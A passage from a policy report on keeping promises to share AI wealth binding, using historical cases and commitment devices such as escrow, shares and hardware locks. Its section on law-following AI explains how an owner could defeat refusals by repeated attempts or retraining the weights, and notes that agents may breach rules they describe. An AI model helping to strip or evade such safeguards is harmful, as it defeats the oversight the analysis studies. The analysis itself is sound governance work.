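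The repeated game predicts this quite well. In 1999 Chad could not have financed its part of the project alone, so the Bank could have denied it the whole pipeline. By 2008 Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, and the Bank could withhold little more than some loans. The frozen account was a stronger threat because it grew with Chad's income, but the arrangement depended on loans that Chad could pay off early. Déby had reason to want money for soldiers, since rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008. Still, a government close to collapse escaped its promise within five years of the first oil.

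The Bank also represented the recipients imperfectly. It had other interests, including good relations with the governments that own it, and villagers in southern Chad had no way to make it hold out longer. Their votes were of little use, because Déby had removed presidential term limits in 2005 and the main opposition boycotted the next election.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans have far better protection than Chadians. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, under a formula set by ordinary law. When officials asked voters in 1999 whether to spend some of those earnings on government, 83% said no.

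In 2016 low oil prices had left Alaska with a deficit of more than $3 billion. The state's dividend formula would have given each resident about $2,050, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of the money, and everyone got $1,022. A couple with three children lost over $5,000.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State* that the governor had acted lawfully. The state constitution forbids reserving state revenue in advance for a particular purpose, with a few exceptions. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for payments into the fund but not for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

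Voters punished Walker to some extent. He abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends. But the legislature still paid less than the formula amount in most years. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given and the same as in 1982, despite more than four decades of inflation.

This was a milder breach than Chad's. Alaska has no state income tax, and the money kept schools and other services open for the same people who lost part of their dividend. Many voters may have preferred a smaller cheque to a new tax, although the cut hurts poor families most, because the dividend is the same for everyone and so makes up a larger share of their income. Voters have also stopped politicians from abolishing the dividend.

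The principal of Alaska's fund has been much safer than the dividend. Nobody can spend the principal without another constitutional amendment, which needs two thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025. People who want a similar fund for AI wealth should probably consider this difference first, because a law that protects the shares but leaves each year's payment to politicians could result in small payments even if the fund grows very large.

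### Flu samples for vaccines

Indonesia, by contrast, had flu virus samples that foreign companies needed. For decades, countries had sent such samples to laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable strains on to vaccine makers. By the end of 2006, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia would have had to buy this vaccine at the market price, and in a pandemic rich countries would have bought most of the supply first.

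So Indonesia stopped sending virus samples. Critics pointed out, with some justification, that this put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because scientists need recent samples to notice when a virus is becoming more dangerous. But other developing countries had the same complaint, and the WHO's members began to negotiate. In May 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

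Under the framework, countries agree to share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that use the network contribute to its funding every year, and in the early years they paid a combined $28 million annually. Vaccine makers that receive samples also sign contracts with the WHO and choose from a list of commitments. For example, a company can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or to reserve 10% for the WHO at an affordable price. These contracts resemble a windfall clause, because the companies sign before anyone knows who will profit from a pandemic or when.

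The previous arrangement for sharing pandemic flu vaccine depended on goodwill. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries and companies pledged about 200 million doses to poorer countries. The WHO delivered 78 million, mostly after the worst had passed. The new contracts ought to do better. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether a company would ship a tenth of its vaccine abroad while its own government demanded all of it. A government could also ban exports, as the United States did with Anthropic's models for nineteen days.

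Indonesia's leverage is also weakening. Laboratories can now reconstruct a flu virus from its genetic sequence, but the contracts cover physical samples. A company that works only from published sequences may owe nothing. A country that supplies data to AI companies could lose leverage in the same way if the companies learn to generate the data themselves.

### Benefits without a vote in the Gulf

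The Gulf monarchies have shared oil wealth with their citizens for half a century or more, although no ruler has put it to a national vote. Citizens have received free health care and schooling, cheap fuel and housing, and above all secure government jobs. In the earlier comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, the threat of revolt explained much of this generosity. The rulers' behaviour in 2011, when uprisings were spreading across the Arab world, fits that explanation.

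In January 2011, Kuwait announced that each citizen would get 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free basic food. In February and March, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in housing, wages and other benefits. His plans included 60,000 new jobs at the interior ministry, which controls the police, so some of the money also paid for repression. Saudi Arabia also sent troops into Bahrain that March to help its king put down protests.

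The same governments have taken benefits away when they thought it was safe. Saudi Arabia cut civil servants' allowances in September 2016, when oil was cheap, and restored them the following April after public complaints. It introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and raised it to 15% in 2020. That year it also stopped a monthly payment of 1,000 riyals, about $267, that it had been giving state employees to cover the rising cost of living. Citizens had no vote on any of this. Even so, Saudi citizens in 2026 are much better off than they would be if the royal family had kept the oil money.

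Foreigners, most of them migrant workers, make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the houses and staff the hospitals, but they receive few of the benefits that citizens do, and the governments can deport those who protest. The rulers share wealth with the people whose discontent could threaten them. If AI companies behaved in the same way, the bookkeeper in Ohio would have reason to expect a share, but the one in Manila would not.

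### The cases side by side

The table groups the cases by the main kind of enforcement power that somebody held, whether or not the recipients held it themselves.

| Enforcement power | Case | How the promisor avoided or weakened it | What recipients got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claim, which the court rejected | Banaban royalties | The judge treated the "trust" as a duty of government | A$10 million as a gift, plus A$1.25 million over the replanting promise |
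| Legal claim, which the court upheld | Native American trust accounts | Congress suspended the duty and limited the funding | $3.4 billion after 16 years, but no full accounting |
| A lender's pressure | Chad's oil law | Chad grew richer and repaid the loans | Two or three years under the original rules |
| Votes | Alaska's dividend | The governor used a veto that the constitution allowed | A smaller dividend each year and an intact fund |
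| Control of an input | Indonesia's flu samples | Companies may come to rely on genetic sequences | Advance contracts for vaccine that no pandemic has tested |
| Fear of unrest | Gulf monarchies | Rulers also paid for police and soldiers | Decades of benefits, with cuts in quiet times |

Two of the promisors got out of their obligations by changing their own laws. Chad rewrote the law that divided its oil money, and Congress suspended the law that required an accounting. This is the problem Acemoglu described, and American judges reduced it but did not eliminate it.

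The cases also suggest that the form of a promise matters less than people tend to assume. The Banabans had a law with the word "trust" in it, while Gulf citizens have mostly relied on royal decrees. Gulf citizens did far better because their rulers still feared them as long as the oil lasted, whereas the Banabans could do nothing to the British government once it had taken their land.

Six cases cannot show how often such promises fail. This report uses these six because each involves a different kind of power and is well documented. Lawsuits and public quarrels leave better records than quiet success does, so the selection probably leaves out promises that a rich party kept for fifty years without dispute, as well as promises broken without anyone noticing. The cases also differ in so many ways that the kind of enforcement power may not explain the results. Saudi Arabia, for instance, has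 had far more oil money to share than Chad.

All of these promisors faced outside checks. British ministers had to face Parliament, Congress had to face voters and the courts, Déby needed foreign companies to pump his oil, and the Gulf's rulers have relied on American military protection. An AI company or government that had outgrown all such pressure would be a new kind of promisor, and past cases offer little evidence of how it would behave. But since promisors under some pressure have often paid late or paid less than they promised, it would be rash to expect better from one that faces no pressure.

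### Votes and redistribution across many countries

In their account of nineteenth-century Europe, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the vote guarantees the poor a share. If so, countries should redistribute more after they become democracies. They tested this with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2013), using data on countries around the world from 1960 to 2010.

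Acemoglu and his colleagues compared each country with itself before and after it gained or lost democracy, because a direct comparison of democracies with dictatorships would be misleading. Sweden, for example, taxes more than Chad for many reasons besides its elections. The researchers also adjusted for worldwide trends in each year and for each country's income and recent level of taxes. Countries often become democracies during a crisis, when tax revenue may already be falling, so without the last two adjustments an ordinary recovery could look like an effect of democracy.

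Acemoglu and his colleagues found that democracy raises tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, for example from 20% to roughly 23%. Democracies also enrolled more children in secondary school. But the researchers found no reliable effect on inequality. It fell a little in some specifications, and in others the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The data may be part of the trouble, since many poor countries measure incomes rarely and badly. Acemoglu and his colleagues also suggest reasons the effect might really be small. A rich elite can lose formal power but keep its influence through lobbying, bribery or control of political parties. Democracy may open jobs and businesses to people the old regime excluded, some of whom will do much better than others. The middle class may use its votes to get benefits for itself, partly at the expense of the poor.

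Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004) that democracies and non-democracies spent similar shares of national income on pensions and other social programmes, after allowing for differences such as income and the age of the population. The clearest differences were in repression. Non-democracies were more likely to use torture and the death penalty, censor the press and keep large armies. The study relied mostly on comparisons between countries, so unmeasured differences could more easily distort the result. But the result is consistent with the Gulf, where unelected rulers have spent heavily on their citizens.

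Acemoglu and his colleagues measured what happened when whole populations gained the vote, but the bookkeeper in Ohio can already vote. She needs a majority to want to spend the gains from AI on people in her position. If AI put nearly everyone out of work, most voters would be in her position, and a payment to everyone would be popular. If it replaced a few million clerks and left most voters in their jobs, they might well prefer a tax cut.

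## Devices meant to keep a promise binding after power has shifted

A majority may outvote displaced clerks in Ohio, and clerks in Manila have no American vote. Both groups would be safer if the party making the promise bound itself early on in a way that still held years later. It could set up a penalty for breaking the promise, hand over so much in advance that it had little left to withhold, or give up its ability to back out.

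*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a penalty a "soft" commitment device because it only changes which choice is most advantageous. It compares a "hard" device to burning one's boats. The paper also separates devices that one party can set up alone from those that need several parties' consent. This distinction matters here because a promisor that set up a device alone can often dismantle it without anyone's consent.

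### Pledges and automatic penalties

The easiest device to set up is a public pledge. A company or government announces what it will give and by when, and voters, customers or foreign governments think worse of it if it doesn't deliver. Precise pledges work better than vague ones because outsiders can check whether they were kept. It is much easier to check whether a company moved 5% of its shares to a named trust by 2028 than whether it "benefited everyone".

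Patell and Guest cite research suggesting that a record of restraint makes a state's reassurances easier to believe. Spending money early proves little about sincerity, but it can strengthen a pledge because voters may be angrier with a leader who breaks a promise after spending billions on it. Regular meetings also help, because a recipient that talks to the promisor's officials every month may notice a change of attitude while it can still react. But a pledge backed only by other people's opinion is especially exposed to the power shift problem.

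A penalty that starts automatically depends less on whether anyone is angry enough to impose it. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If another party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them off. Permanent members can usually veto sanctions, but here they could veto only that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

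Iran had no matching device, so when the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran could only stop meeting its own commitments. Stronger parties have more say over the terms, so automatic penalties will probably tend to fall on weaker ones.

Recipients could still make the penalty for a broken promise automatic. Suppose the countries of Southeast Asia licensed an AI company to sell there for one year at a time, and each licence lapsed unless the company had paid that year's share of the benefits. No government would then need the courage to punish the company, because the licence would lapse on its own. The penalty would stop working once the company could do without the region's customers. It could also take effect by mistake, for example if a bank's error held up the payment and hospitals lost access to their software. Patell and Guest see a dilemma in this, since any procedure for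 stopping a mistaken penalty also gives the promisor a way to stop a deserved one.

### Early transfer

A provider that delivers benefits early has less left to withhold. The state in the earlier example, which gives up an AI programme worth 80 for promised benefits worth 100, can accept at most a 20% chance of a broken promise. If it receives 60 at the start and expects 40 later, it can accept a chance of up to 50%, because 60 plus half of 40 is 80. If it receives 80 at the start, it doesn't need to trust the provider, but the provider has to trust the state not to take the benefits and secretly continue its programme.

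For the bookkeeper in Ohio, early transfer would mean a lump sum. Replacing a $40,000 salary for twenty years takes about $595,000 today if the money earns 3% a year. She could use it to buy an annuity. An ordinary insurer would then owe her the income, and courts should find an insurer much easier to control than a dominant AI company. But doing the same for five million workers would cost about $3 trillion, twice Anthropic's value at its offer price, and a company can't pay for that in 2026 with profits it hopes to make in 2040.

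Recipients also need to be able to keep what they receive. The promisor's government may freeze accounts held in its country's banks, and a fund's managers may spend the money badly. The Banabans' experience on Rabi suggests that a recipient's own government can take over the body that holds the money. But if a family has already used a payment to build a house or train a nurse, the benefit would be very hard to take back, however strong the promisor becomes.

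### Staged exchange

If neither side is willing to go first, they can trade in small steps. Suppose the state closes its programme a quarter at a time. Each quarter is worth 20 to the state, and the provider pays 25 after each closure. If the provider cheats at the first step, the state loses 20. If it cheats at the second, the state has given up 40 and received 25, so it loses 15. The possible loss falls to 10 at the third step and 5 at the fourth. If the state closed everything before being paid, it could lose 80.

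The provider has a reason to pay at every step except the last, because until then it wants the rest of the programme closed. A state that foresees this will keep the last quarter of its programme. The third step then becomes the last and the same reasoning applies to it, so two perfectly calculating parties might never begin. Real people often cooperate for several rounds of such games, and the parties can improve their chances by leaving no fixed final step, for example by adding a new year to the deal every year.

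Real programmes also don't divide so neatly. A laboratory with half its chips may be unable to train a competitive model at all, and the state would then lose far more than 20 from the first closure.

Each side will want its own steps to be reversible and the other's to be permanent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran put about two thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges into internationally monitored storage instead of destroying them. After the United States withdrew, Iran could bring them back into use, and from 2019 it exceeded the agreed limits. The provider of AI benefits might accept a similar arrangement, in which a state that stops developing its own AI seals its data centres and moves its engineers to other research. But the stored chips would go out of date, so after a few years the state could no longer credibly threaten to restart.

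A stronger promisor may also destroy the other side's fallback. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

### Escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the promisor's assets and returns them only if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest prefer this to relying on reputation, because a promisor that breaks its word loses something concrete even if nobody is angry with it. They have the American promise of restraint in mind, but the same design could secure a promise to share benefits. They also describe three difficulties with escrow.

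If the agreement returns the promisor's assets on a fixed date, the promisor can simply wait until then. The agreement could instead return them some years after the promisor reaches a particular level of AI capability. The recipients would have some protection during those years, which they could use to negotiate a better arrangement or catch up.

The deposit also has to be large enough. Suppose a company with an income of 100 has promised to pay out 5% of its income each year. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the repeated game, breaking the promise permanently saves it about 50 in today's money, so the deposit must be worth at least 50. If its income then rises to 1,000, breaking the promise saves it about 500, and the old deposit no longer deters it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as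 prized historical artefacts. A very rich government might still mind losing the original Declaration of Independence, but it seems unlikely to send it abroad as a deposit.

Escrow is more useful for promises that a gift of shares can't replace, such as a promise not to cut off a country's access to a model, than for promises to share income. A company could back a promise of 5% of its income by putting its own shares in escrow, since their value would rise with its income. But that would take about 5% of the shares, which the company could give to the recipients instead.

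The third difficulty is that a sufficiently powerful promisor might take its deposit back by force. The holder could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it learned of a breach. The promisor would then have to attack its victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder than attacking one of them.

### Chips in somebody else's country

Patell and Guest's most practical idea is a deposit that the promisor never gets back but can keep using. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a place where it has little control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would stay there indefinitely, so nobody would have to choose a date for returning them.

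Holding computing power abroad as security for a promise might suit benefit sharing quite well. If a company kept a fifth of its computing power there, losing it would probably cost far more than the company could save by withholding 5% of its income. Disabling the chips remotely would not help the company, since it would lose the use of them anyway.

A suitable host is hard to find. The Philippines relies on the United States for its defence, so it might give way under American pressure. China would not, but the United States is very unlikely to send its best chips there. Any host might also act in its own interest, by seizing the chips when nobody had broken a promise or by letting the promisor pay it to ignore a breach that hurt only Malawi.

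Computing power held abroad as a deposit can also become a smaller share of a company's total without anyone removing it. Suppose a company has 20% of its computing power abroad, then doubles its capacity at home every year and adds nothing abroad. After three years, the foreign share is about 3%. The agreement would therefore have to set a minimum share, and someone would have to count the chips at home to check it.

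### Owning part of the company

Shares let a company hand over today a claim on part of the profits it may make in 2040. A trust could hold the shares for the recipients, as in the share-based version of the windfall clause, or the recipients could buy them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

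In one example, a company might offer Class A shares with one vote each to anyone in the world, and Class B shares with ten votes each to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might go to founders and other key parties. A single country might own up to 20% of the company. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some votes, and foreign governments could regulate the company's products at home. Governments that hosted its data centres could seize them as a last resort.

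If the Philippine government bought 1% of Anthropic at its offer price, it would pay $15 billion, or about $130 per Filipino. If the company's value then grew tenfold and it issued no new shares, the stake would be worth about $1,300 per Filipino, and the gain would not depend on a board choosing to be generous. But the government could lose most of its money if the company failed. Malawi could hardly buy the same stake, since $15 billion is more than its economy produces in a year.

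Bostrom acknowledges that poor countries would have little influence under his model, but estimates that ownership would be slightly less unequal than in an American government project. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. This is a useful reply to people who think nationalisation would be fairer. But a Malawian family with no shares gets nothing directly in either case, unless a charity or government buys some on its behalf.

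Much of the shareholders' protection would come from one another. If American politicians, pension funds and wealthy families owned shares in the company, they would have their own reasons to oppose seizing it, which would also help protect a shareholder such as a pension fund in Manila. Bostrom compares this to multinational firms that bring in prominent local families as partners when they invest in countries with unreliable courts. The protection is weaker if the government can single out foreigners. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine, while other investors kept access to their assets.

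Bostrom argues that property is safer than a treaty. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop. Once the bomb existed, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to develop its own at great expense. Close cooperation resumed in 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. American courts will apply a later act of Congress over even a ratified treaty. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation.

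Compensation for a broken promise may come late and in the wrong form. In the 1870s the United States took the Black Hills, which the Sioux held under an 1868 treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sioux were owed about $100 million. They have refused the money, which has since grown to about $2 billion, because they want the land. Cash could be an even poorer substitute for an AI company, if the company's real value lay in controlling the technology.

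Even if it seized nothing, the host government would tax the company's profits before foreign shareholders received any. Bostrom admits this is a reason for other countries to prefer a project that several governments own jointly.

The promise not to impose punitive taxes also divides the recipients. It reassures a government fund in Manila, but the bookkeeper in Ohio may own no shares and might want the company taxed heavily. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant replied that the model leaves room for higher taxes on the very largest gains, such as an extra 10% on those above $1 trillion, but not for rates close to 100%. Another objected that the model would make a vast windfall for founders and early investors look legitimate.

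Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. Shares are entries in a register that courts enforce, so their value depends on the host state's willingness to obey its courts.

### AI that refuses to help

Promisors that act through AI agents might build the promise into them. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following agents plausibly desirable. In the earlier example, Alder doubted a deal to split profits because Birch's agent might secretly send money to Birch's shareholders. A law-following agent would refuse to do anything illegal for Birch, including bribing the judge.

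Breaking a contract is usually not a crime, so an agent that refused only to commit crimes might help Birch break this one. The two firms could therefore agree that their agents must treat the deal as law. They could also agree to give each other equally good AI lawyers, so that neither could win a dispute by having a better one.

AI agents that follow the law give no protection against a promisor that can change it. When Congress suspended the Interior Department's duty to account for Native Americans' money, a law-following accounting agent could have legally stopped work. *Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, offers a possible remedy. States would designate a treaty, and their agents would follow instructions unless doing so would breach it. Before acting, an agent would check whether its plan was compatible with the treaty. A later act of Congress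 would not change the treaty's text, although the government might try to replace the agent.

Refusals protect some promises better than others. An agent can refuse to help attack a country or hide profits, but a promisor can break a promise to pay by doing nothing. To enforce a promise to pay, the agent would have to control the payments itself or refuse other work until the money had gone out. For example, an agent that ran a company's accounts might decline to pay dividends to shareholders until the recipients had their share.

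Refusals are still unreliable, which is a serious weakness in this device. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal problem and then decide to refuse. A system might write a sensible paragraph about a treaty and then breach the treaty anyway. Small error rates also matter when the owner wants the agent to fail. If an agent refuses a forbidden request 99.9% of the time, an owner who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An owner with the model's weights may not need that many attempts, because a little more training can remove the refusals.

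### Locks in the hardware

Whoever makes the promise could build the restriction into the chips that run the AI. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms that would enforce agreed limits on what the chips can do. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. They also warn that a limit on dangerous uses might be hard to draw, since a system good at ordinary research may produce results with military uses.

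Another kind of lock would require other countries' permission to keep a data centre running. In Bostrom's version, several countries each hold a secret digital key that they use to send signed messages, and the machines keep working only while enough messages arrive. If twelve countries hold keys and the data centres need five messages, any eight countries can shut them down by withholding their messages.

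If the locks let the machines run with approval from any five of the twelve countries, the promisor could treat five countries well and stop paying the other seven. If they require approval from eleven, any two countries could stop the machines, and might use this power to demand more than the promisor had promised. In either case, the promisor can escape by building data centres without locks, so recipients need a way to find them.

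### Checking known systems and finding hidden ones

For guarantees built into AI or hardware, the recipients have to verify that the systems they know about obey the rule and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about, according to Patell and Guest. But the promisor may not want outsiders, especially rivals, to look closely at its best technology.

Researchers made some progress on these problems in 2026:

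- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines methods such as chip tracking, site inspections and export controls. An agreement could set a threshold of computing power above which a breach becomes possible, so that inspectors could ignore everything smaller. The paper considers only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and it does not cover consumer graphics cards.
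- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips and process it for later checks. Inspectors would get raw evidence of how the promisor had used the chips, but they would still have to work out whether the use was allowed. The device is a schematic design.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at limits on research, which may matter if better methods let a promisor build powerful systems with fewer chips. It admits that work of this kind could also serve as a guide for evaders.
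- Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, offer a way to enforce agreed constraints throughout an agent's dealings with a system, without either party having to inspect or trust the other's agent. This could help if all the promisor's payments passed through such a system, but it would not reveal money earned elsewhere.

A promise to share AI profits may need less verification than a promise never to use AI against a country, which is much harder to check because a single hidden system could break it. Recipients of shared profits mainly need to know how much the promisor earns, and a count of its chips would give them a rough check. If a company's computing power grew fivefold while its reported profits stayed flat, they would have good reason to ask for an audit.

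### Successor systems and rules that nobody can change

A promisor might obey every rule built into its present AI systems, then use those systems to design a successor without the rules. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same rule. This would be very hard to do reliably. Even if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the rule on intact, the rule would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If AI systems took over most AI research, ten generations might not take long.

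Making a rule impossible to alter could also be dangerous. AI developers want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and an unalterable rule would prevent that. The same method could make a bad or malicious rule permanent. Suppose the designers decided in 2028 to divide a share of profits equally among countries. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive as much as India, and a region could multiply its payments by splitting into several states. If nobody could change the rule, disputes over those payments might continue for centuries.

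One compromise is a rule that can change only if both the promisor and the recipients agree. But the recipients would then need a key, a veto or some other power that the promisor could not get around, and the built-in rule was meant to remove the need for such power.

### Comparing the devices

A decisive strategic advantage is the hardest test for these devices, because its holder could ignore courts, rivals and public opinion. The judgments in the table are rough, since nobody has tried most of the devices on a promisor this strong.

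| Device | Effect on the promisor | Must recipients hold power? | Would it survive a decisive strategic advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Breaking it costs reputation | No, but somebody must be able to punish the promisor | Hardly at all |
| Automatic penalty | Breaking it brings a penalty by default | Yes, or their allies must | No, unless the promisor still needs what it would lose |
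| Early transfer | It has less left to withhold | Only enough to keep what they receive | Yes for money already spent, but not for assets it can seize |
| Staged exchange | It risks losing the later steps | Yes, a fallback that they can restart | Only for the steps already completed |
| Escrow | It forfeits a deposit | No, but the holder must be independent | Only if the deposit is still valuable and out of reach |
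| Chips abroad | It loses computing power | No, unless they are the host | Perhaps briefly, until it replaces the chips |
| Shares | Part of its profits belongs to others | No, if courts and other owners protect them | Only if the host state still respects property |
| Rules in the AI | Its agents refuse to help | Mainly at the start, to get the rules installed and checked | Possibly, if every successor obeys them |
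| Hardware locks | Its machines stop without permission | Yes, if recipients hold the keys | Only until it builds machines without locks |

Patell and Guest think several measures together may reassure other states when no single one would. How much the combination helps depends on whether the measures would fail for the same reason. If three measures each have a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 1%. If all three depend on American courts, that chance could be close to 20%. So a recipient that already owns shares in an American company probably gains less from a deposit in a New York bank than from hosting some of the company's chips.
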